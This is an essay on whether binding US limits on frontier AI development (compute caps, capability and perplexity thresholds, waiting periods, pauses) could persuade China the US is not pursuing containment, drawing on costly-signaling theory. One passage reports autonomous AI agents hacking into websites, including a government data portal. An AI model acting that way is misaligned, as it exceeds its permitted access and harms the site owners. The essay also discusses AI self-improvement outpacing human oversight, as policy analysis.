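# Binding limits on US frontier AI developers as a signal of sincerity toward China

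## Why would limits on American AI developers matter to China?

Frontier developers, such as the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Engineers train a model by running large amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of one). By that rule, a model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the market leader in 2023, a little over two months.

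Compute is also the ingredient of AI that a government can most easily control, because advanced chips come from a handful of factories, while ideas spread through papers and people. A government can deny chips to a rival, as the United States has done to China since October 2022, or cap how much compute its own companies may use. Some proposals would have the United States restrain its own developers as well, through ceilings on compute or capability, pauses, or safety conditions on further development, partly in the hope that Chinese leaders would then see American warnings about AI as sincere.

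These proposals concern binding limits, which a court or regulator can enforce against the developer. A company can rewrite its own promises when a competitor pulls ahead, and those promises commit nobody else. Any aim of keeping China behind would also be the US government's, so a Chinese observer would have to judge it from the government's actions. A promise by OpenAI, even one it kept, would mostly be evidence of what OpenAI's managers think.

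### Where the suspicion comes from

Many Chinese officials and analysts think the United States wants to contain China, as it did the Soviet Union, by keeping it technologically behind. Their main evidence is the export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. A note to corporate clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), places the controls within a larger effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military purposes. The firm has no reason to favor the Chinese view, so it is reasonable for Chinese analysts to describe the controls the same way.

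Washington has both tightened and loosened the controls since 2023. In October of that year the bureau barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes a gap in this wording that apparently let Chinese companies rent time on the best chips in data centres owned by others, though they could not lawfully buy the chips themselves. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the leading importers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing scheme that also covered the weights of certain models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and later allowed licensed sales to China of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip.

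Then, on 16 November 2026, the bureau closed the rental gap. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. The threshold is an aggregate processing performance of 12 million on the bureau's scale, or roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run uses. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which might surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, according to The National Law Review. The same rule formally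 rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

The evidence is mixed on whether this record amounts to containment. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) A government set on containment regardless of the consequences would not have licensed the H200 or let the Diffusion Rule lapse. But the loosening in 2025 came amid protests from American industry and allies, so it is weak evidence of goodwill toward China, and controls have generally tightened since 2022.

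Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, also in Global Times, the scholar Chen Hong of East China Normal University spoke of a "policy of technological containment", though he attributed the rule's haste to domestic pressure and disputes between US departments.

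American leaders' statements about AI support the same conclusion. At the September summit in Washington, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. He attributed the calls for brakes to a wish to stop American progress (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Both sides, then, suspect that a plea to slow down is a competitor's trick. Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the country "must stay ahead" of China and that its AI companies must "maintain their substantial lead" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026).

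### Two messages that a limit might carry

Bessent argued that foreign AI systems are dangerous, especially in cyberattacks, and that American laboratories must keep their lead because they are the country's "shield" against these systems. Someone can sincerely believe this argument, which treats the danger of AI as a reason to stay ahead of China.

An American limit might therefore show that Americans believe AI is dangerous, or that they are not trying to keep China behind. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. A Chinese analyst who became convinced that American leaders feared AI would have no reason to stop suspecting containment, and might suspect it more, since frightened leaders have a motive to keep AI out of a rival's hands. Conversely, an administration that dismissed all talk of catastrophe and sold China any chip it asked for would give excellent evidence against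 containment but none that AI is dangerous.

Suppose Congress barred developers from training more capable models until their existing ones had passed certain safety tests, but left the chip rules unchanged. Developers would lose money and time, so Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that legislators took the danger seriously, although the legislators might instead be responding to voters' concerns or acting on a dislike of technology companies. The law would be weak evidence about whether the US was trying to contain China. Chinese companies would still be unable to buy the best chips, and if the American lead were a year and the tests took two months, a government determined to stay ahead could accept the delay and keep most of its lead. A limit that used up most of the lead would be stronger evidence against containment, because a government bent on containment would be giving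 up the advantage it wanted. Such a limit would be a costly signal, meaning an act that persuades because someone who was pretending would not make the sacrifice.

The two messages also bear on different decisions in China. If Chinese leaders believed that American fears were genuine and well informed, they would have a reason to look harder at their own laboratories, whatever they thought of American motives. To join the United States in slowing down, they would need some assurance that the slowdown was not meant to lock in the current ranking. People who argue for American self-restraint often shift from one message to the other without saying so. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing the pace of frontier development, a Chinese reader could accept everything he said about the risks and still ask who would be ahead when the slowdown ended.

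### Who the Chinese audience is

"China" here means several groups with different roles. Xi Jinping and the few leaders around him make the decisions. One of those leaders, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, handles the AI talks with Bessent. The commerce ministry deals with chip rules and retaliation, while the foreign ministry speaks for the government day to day. State media carry the official line at home and abroad, with some room for commentary. Technical advisers matter because they can work out whether a given cap on training compute would constrain an American developer or is well above anything the developer planned to use.

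Security scholars tend to focus on the long-term contest between the US and China rather than on individual measures. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the November meeting between Trump and Xi the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's basic choice of strategic competition. A scholar who holds that view will not change it because of one statute.

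Chinese developers have their own interests. They want compute, and an American slowdown would give them time to catch up. Yet they have ordered few H200 chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says this is because the Chinese are trying to build their own supply of chips. If so, even generously relaxing export controls might now earn less trust than it would have in 2022, because Chinese companies have already begun to plan around the next restriction.

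Chinese officials' public statements are an imperfect guide to what they think. On November 17th the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On the 18th Xi broke with nearly five decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport, and on the 19th he praised Trump's efforts on relations between the two countries. Both the threat and the friendly gestures served a purpose in the bargaining, and neither is good evidence of whether Xi thinks American policy is containment. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that officials in Beijing attribute the latest curbs to divisions inside the American administration, which is a more complicated view than the one the spokesmen gave.

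There are also more ordinary reasons for caution. Spokesmen repeat agreed language, and the editors of a state newspaper choose which scholars to quote. A Chinese scholar who thinks the official line is mistaken has little to gain by saying so in print. Optimism can also stay private. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to people on both sides and reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?") that the prospects for cooperation looked better than some months earlier. That commentary is itself public and no doubt has its own purpose. But neither denunciation nor polite applause after an American limit would prove whether the limit had persuaded anyone. What Chinese negotiators are prepared to agree to is better evidence.

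### The official channel and its state in November 2026

The US and Chinese governments now have a forum where they could agree to limits. At the September summit, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, presents both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording when asked about the term. The ministry continued to use its own wording.

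OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks online by themselves) had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, the US government would need a way to convince China that this was not a deliberate attack. An incident channel could provide one. The Straits Times took up this point in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which also quotes the investor Stephen Wu on whether the text defines an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel, both of which remained open.

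Yuyuan Tantian's account of the Chinese agenda for November starts from similar gaps. The two sides would first have to agree on grades of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which events a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. Yuyuan Tantian also calls for China to participate fully in discussions of AI and for more countries to be heard. The plans Bessent set out on 10 November overlap considerably with this agenda. He spoke of exchanges on evaluating advanced models before release, on preserving human control, and on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

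None of this would limit what an American developer may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to AFP that Trump could approve the talks because he felt sure of the American lead. Chan thought any kind of arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". So American support for the talks rests partly on confidence in a lead that a serious limit would reduce.

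Awkwardly, Bessent leads the American side in talks about shared danger and also had charge of cutting Chinese companies off from rented chips. He runs the Treasury, which wrote and directed the November chip rule with the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group had told Reuters beforehand that the Chinese government was watching for a shift from "strategic stability" to "strategic containment", as To Thema Online reported in *Συνάντηση Τραμπ*.

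In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. But no written statement from the meeting included that agreement, as VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese summary promised, in general terms, more cooperation on AI.

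The incident channel was not yet working when the leaders met, several people familiar with the discussions told Reuters in mid-November. They did not explain the delay, but said that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent and He had held the first round of the dialogue in September, and both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue to begin"). Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") that the talks take up what developers must do before they release a system.

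## What limits on American developers have been proposed?

Most people who have proposed limits on American frontier developers were concerned with domestic safety. When they mention China, they often cite it as a reason not to restrict developers too much. Chinese officials would therefore have to infer good faith from rules written for another purpose. How easily they could do so would depend on what a regulator would measure, what a developer would have to do on reaching the limit, and who could make the developer comply.

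### Compute caps

A compute cap is a legal ceiling on the training compute that goes into a model, or on the computing capacity that a developer may use. A regulator can apply it before training starts, because the developer already knows how large the model will be and roughly how much text it will process. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data. By the rule of six operations per weight for every token, it needs

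6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or about a week's work for 50,000 H100s.

Governments have mostly used compute thresholds to decide which developers must give them information or take extra precautions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act imposes additional duties above 10²⁵. The model in the example is below the American threshold and just above the European one, but neither rule would have stopped anyone from training it.

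Published proposals for actual caps differ by a factor of a thousand. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, suggests a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 80 times what the example needs. A 2025 draft international agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, a twelfth of what the example needs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so MIRI's cap would prohibit anyone from training such a model again by the same methods.

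The limits are deliberately strict because MIRI's researchers want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone knows how to build it safely. Their draft centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how such a regime would work. Governments would prohibit training above the threshold and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory to ensure that they went only to these centres, and use monitoring mechanisms in the hardware to check for forbidden training. Each government would enforce these rules at home and let the others verify compliance. People could still use existing models.

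The draft agreement counts a cluster as large if it has more capacity than 16 H100s. That is far less than the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training run. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so someone who hid one could do little with it.

Barnett focuses on training because it is much easier to detect than the use of a model. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Once a dangerous model exists, a government also can't easily prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

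Better algorithms are the main threat to a fixed cap on training compute. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the law caps training at 10²⁴, the model will fall under the cap once the requirement has dropped by a factor of 100. That would take a little over four years at the slow rate and less than fourteen months at the fast rate.

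The government could keep lowering the cap, but it would then have to monitor smaller clusters and eventually people's own graphics cards. MIRI's researchers would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks some restriction of this kind is probably necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months. I expect governments would find it the hardest part of the regime to enforce, because inspectors would have to interview researchers about their work rather than just count chips.

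Developers could also get around a cap by splitting a training run among many small clusters, or by running a finished model for longer on each problem, which can raise its performance without adding to its training compute.

An American cap without foreign partners would be simpler to run, since a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips. But Barnett does not recommend that any country do this alone. He warns that a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification.

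### Capability thresholds and if-then requirements

A regulator worried about what a model can do might prefer a capability threshold, which is a measured level of ability at which a rule begins to apply. The rule might be a ceiling that nobody may pass until the authorities raise it. More often it is an if-then requirement, which lets the developer continue once certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer must secure the weights against theft and block such requests before training anything more capable.

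If-then requirements began as company policy. Painter (2025), of METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, describes them in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* as conditional red lines that tell a company when it needs stronger security. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, admitted that many of these commitments were vague and thinly justified. He compared them to the first version of a product, released to find its faults, and wanted policymakers to encourage constant revision.

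That was a sensible way to start when nobody knew how to manage the risks, but a foreign government can't rely much on a commitment designed to be constantly revised.

Even a fixed threshold does little if the developer decides for itself whether it has crossed it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the company's safety framework, notes that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, but none tested its ability to improve AI. OpenAI had also never defined the safeguards that would allow it to go past its "critical" level. The critique suggests a more concrete threshold, the ability to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading conference, would accept, which might take a good researcher two months without AI. People could still disagree about which papers count, but they would be using the same test.

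The government could instead regulate the estimated danger itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that each company must incur less than a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit would still run a risk of about 11% over a year. Unlike a compute cap, such a rule would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. But risk assessment is subjective. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and the developer would have a strong incentive to hire whichever one gave the lower estimate.

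### OpenAI's perplexity thresholds

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed both a ceiling and an if-then requirement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

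They would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model works by giving a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, testers take text that was not in the training data and look up the probability *pᵢ* that the model gave to each token that did come next. They then average over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

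The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who set it out eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. An OpenAI model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models give the right token has risen from 37% to 47%, and would reach about 50% in the range that worries him. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

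Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a more capable model under a compute cap, but it will reach a perplexity threshold sooner. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and largely agrees.

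Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later training, including the kind that teaches a model to reason at length. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's own figures, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. If regulators in 2023 had set a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have made nearly all of that progress without reaching it.

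Pachocki acknowledges this problem and several others. Developers test their models on different data, and he reported results on OpenAI's internal code, which a rival could not use without seeing it. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. And since some text is impossible to predict, the score has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, a tiny improvement might mean a large gain in ability, so a regulator could not tell how much danger a further drop of a hundredth would add. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low score does not prove accuracy.

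Despite these faults, regulators could still use perplexity as one measure among several. The larger problem is that no limit exists yet. Pachocki set no first threshold and no date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also left open what safety milestone would allow developers to continue, how anyone would measure it, and who would verify it. The statement of 30 November narrows the milestone to monitoring but names no enforcer. It describes standards that companies would share, and Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Congress could write a perplexity threshold into law, but for now the plan is another company promise.

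### Amodei's five principles

A few hours before OpenAI's statement appeared, Dario Amodei published a proposal that does give the government power to stop a developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to his September essay, outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Two news reports give the details: Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic delays pretraining of its next AI model by at least six weeks; CEO proposes five principles for regulation"). The law would have five parts:

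1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers with a government licence, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, regulators could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
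3. Every frontier developer would admit independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
4. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of any model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

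Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps but proposes no values. He would have a qualified agency set them, and mentions CAISI, the government's AI testing body, as a candidate. There is good reason to leave the numbers out of the statute, since AI can be transformed in the several years Congress may take to act, as Amodei complained in an earlier essay. But this also means that nobody can yet say how strict the law would be. The agency could set the thresholds so high that they restrain no one, and a new administration could turn a near-pause into a formality without changing the statute.

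Amodei would make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed, and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He argues that compliance should be mandatory, as it is with the rules for aircraft and medicines, because one company that ignored voluntary standards could endanger everyone.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* mainly objects that much of this would not constrain companies. The big laboratories already test their models and let outsiders do so, and a company could satisfy the letter of a reporting rule with a report that told regulators little. Mowshowitz also says that embedded evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. These criticisms apply much less to the power to block training, because a company has a strong reason to cooperate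 with a regulator that can stop it from training its next model.

There is also some doubt about whether Anthropic would lobby for the law its chief executive describes. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of the organisation LawAI says the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight. It also mentions an Anthropic draft bill from October that would have overridden state laws, whereas the essay now opposes broad federal override. Amodei may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been a bargaining position, but a sceptic in Beijing would still have reasons for caution.

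For such a reader, the most important part of Amodei's proposal may lie outside the five principles. He wants the United States to keep its chip export controls and limit China's remote access to data centres while regulating its own companies. Zvi lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. So the package could be good evidence that some Americans take the dangers seriously, but it doesn't assure China that the United States won't try to contain it. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he doesn't think this requires the United States to stop trying to stay ahead.

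### How a waiting period would work

The waiting period, the newest of these ideas, targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little or no human involvement. Amodei says models cannot yet do this alone but may be able to soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The danger is that models would build better models faster than people could examine them. A compulsory delay would give researchers time to study each new model before it helped make the next one.

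One proposal is a waiting period, which looks simple because it runs from a date. It starts when a developer finishes training a much more capable model. Until it ends, the developer may use the model for safety work but not to advance future frontier models. A 60-day wait would limit AI systems to six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four, no matter how fast they worked.

The immediate effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. If the old model let them work half as fast as the new one, a 90-day wait would set them back about 45 days. As the gap in usefulness between generations grew, the setback would approach the full 90 days. The rule would slow developers little now and much more once AI did most of the research, which is when Amodei thinks it is needed. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts only 14 days.

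The phrase "much more capable" is open to dispute. A developer might train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and claim that none of them triggered the rule. The exemption for safety work creates a similar problem, since research into how a model works can also show how to build a stronger one. An agency would need people inside the company who could see what researchers were using the model for, so this rule depends heavily on the embedded evaluators. Outside observers could not check compliance by counting chips or looking at a data centre from above.

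### Pauses and bans

A full pause would stop all training of more capable models, either for a set time or until the authorities were satisfied about safety. Lawmakers could impose it by statute or let a regulator declare it after a serious incident. They would still need to define which training it covered, probably with a compute or capability threshold.

A pause on training also would not stop research into better algorithms. At the rates Barnett cites, a year of algorithmic progress would let a developer resume training as if it had 3 to 60 times as much compute. Unless the pause covered that research too, developers could make up much of the delay soon after the pause ended.

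Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That reason holds only if those states would keep developing AI. Anthropic has suggested a "global coordination mechanism", loosely modeled on nuclear arms control, that could slow or even pause development everywhere. Scientific American reports that the company gave few specifics but said all the leading laboratories would have to take part. Zvi reasonably wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, his objection is to a pause that some parties don't join, and negotiations with China might change who joins.

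The most restrictive proposal in Congress is a permanent ban on "superintelligent" systems. Representative Greg Casar of Texas says that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The ban's effect would depend on how the law defined superintelligence and when officials had to apply that definition. If they could act only after a developer had built such a system, the ban would come too late to prevent the danger Casar has in mind.

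An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to requiring a licence. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, it would have the Department of Energy test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that deployed such a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not cap training, so a company could still build a more capable model as long as it did not deploy it. Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026.

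### What the proposals ask of China

A unilateral limit applies whatever China does, while a conditional limit starts, continues or ends depending on what China does. Some proposals are also conditional on what rival companies do. OpenAI's managers want assurance that a cautious developer will not fall behind a careless one, and an agreement among American companies alone could provide it.

Most of these proposals were written to improve safety in the United States. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's earlier framework for regulation, is "written primarily with the US federal government in mind". MIRI's draft is the main exception because it makes China a partner in the agreement, but its purpose is to stop dangerous training everywhere rather than to demonstrate American sincerity.

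| Proposal | Binding? | Unilateral or conditional? | Meant as a message to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement and the regime that Barnett describes | Yes, through an international agreement and national laws | Conditional on other states' verified compliance | No, but China would be a central party |
| Amodei's five principles | Yes, if Congress enacts them | Unilateral | No; he would keep export controls on China |
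| OpenAI's evolving limits | No; the proposal names no enforcer | Depends on agreement among developers | No |
| Anthropic's global slowdown or pause, as reported by Scientific American | Unspecified | Depends on the leading laboratories taking part | No, though it would be global |
| Sanders–Casar ban, as reported by Common Dreams | Yes, if Congress enacts it | Unilateral, as Casar describes it | No; the stated concern is human control |
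| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Yes, if Congress enacts it | Unilateral | No |

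## When does self-restraint count as evidence of good faith?

An American government that wanted to contain China would have good reason to deny it, and could give the same speeches about the dangers of AI as a sincere government. Chinese officials would therefore learn more from a signal that required the United States to give something up.

Economists developed the idea of costly signaling in the 1970s to explain, among other things, why employers value degrees. In Michael Spence's model, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree. A degree is therefore evidence of ability, even if the applicant learned nothing useful. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) applied the idea to states and distinguished two ways for leaders to make a message costly. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public promise that voters would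 punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive immediately, such as mobilizing troops.

Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that Fearon's distinction between tying hands and sinking costs cleared up a common confusion between commitment and signaling. A government that ties its hands changes what it will want to do later, while one that sinks costs reveals what it already wants. Either might satisfy Chinese leaders. They could feel safe with an American government they distrusted if breaking its word would hurt it enough.

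### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020) noticed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the government incurs them and whether they depend on what it does afterwards. That makes four combinations, and Fearon had described two of them. The AI examples are illustrations.

| | Same cost whatever the government does later | Cost depends on what the government does later |
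|---|---|---|
| Due now | Sunk cost: ordering a developer to destroy a half-trained model | Reducible cost: paying for safety research that is most useful if the limit stays |
| Due later | Installment cost: losing some progress to a waiting period after every new model | Tied hands: promising voters and allies to keep a compute cap |

A destroyed model is gone even if the government lifts the limit on developers a month later. A promise to keep a cap, by contrast, hurts the president only if he breaks it and loses votes or allies.

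One problem specific to installment costs is that the government might stop incurring them. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. The construction cost is sunk, but maintenance has to be paid for every year, and an ally has to guess how long the United States will keep paying. A Chinese analyst would likewise have to guess how long a 90-day waiting period would stay in law, since any later Congress could repeal it. Quek concludes that installment costs of this sort may need tied hands to support them.

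Reducible costs are ones that a government pays up front and can recover by keeping its word. Quek's main examples are threats. A state that builds bomb shelters spends money, but war would then hurt it less, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. A state that wants to reassure a rival needs an expense that it recovers by holding back.

Most real signals mix several kinds. To pass a compute cap, a president would have to fight Congress and the technology companies (sunk). The United States would then lose some progress every year (installment), and a later president could undo the cap only by repealing it in public (tied hands).

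Quek also tested how much each kind of cost persuades people. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatened to go to war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

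| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs made a threat more convincing at the low level. Ratings for the other three dipped slightly compared with no cost, though the dips could be chance. Fearon had suspected something like this, because a state that accepts a small cost when it could have accepted a large one may reveal how little it is willing to bear. High installment costs were not clearly more convincing than no cost either, which suggests that people discount future costs.

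The participants were ordinary Americans judging threats between invented countries, so the results are weak evidence of how Chinese officials would judge an act of reassurance. But if the same pattern holds for those officials, a modest American limit, such as a two-month testing delay, might earn no more trust than a speech.

### The theory applied to AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four kinds of cost to AI. Its examples of tied hands include unilateral policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. It classes licensing requirements for AI algorithms and spending on test facilities as sunk costs. Installment costs include long-term verification and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres, and reducible costs include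 investments in models whose workings people can understand.

Some of these examples could go under another heading. Setting up a licensing scheme is a sunk cost, for example, but developers would go on paying for as long as the law required licences. The larger problem, for anyone worried about containment, is that even a government determined to keep China behind could easily send most of these signals, such as making policy statements, voting for resolutions and building test facilities. CSET's main concern was to keep governments from misreading each other and stumbling into a conflict, and easy signals may well help with that.

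CSET looked at three cases: military AI, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' decisions about releasing language models. In the third case, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something comparable, which the report treats as an installment cost. Anthropic gave up early customers to avoid hastening a race, but an outsider could have thought the product wasn't ready.

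Two of CSET's warnings apply directly to an American limit. First, signals that a government sends at the same time may contradict each other, as they would if Congress capped American developers in the same month that the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules. Second, disclosing the details that would convince a rival may also reveal what a company or an army wants to keep secret.

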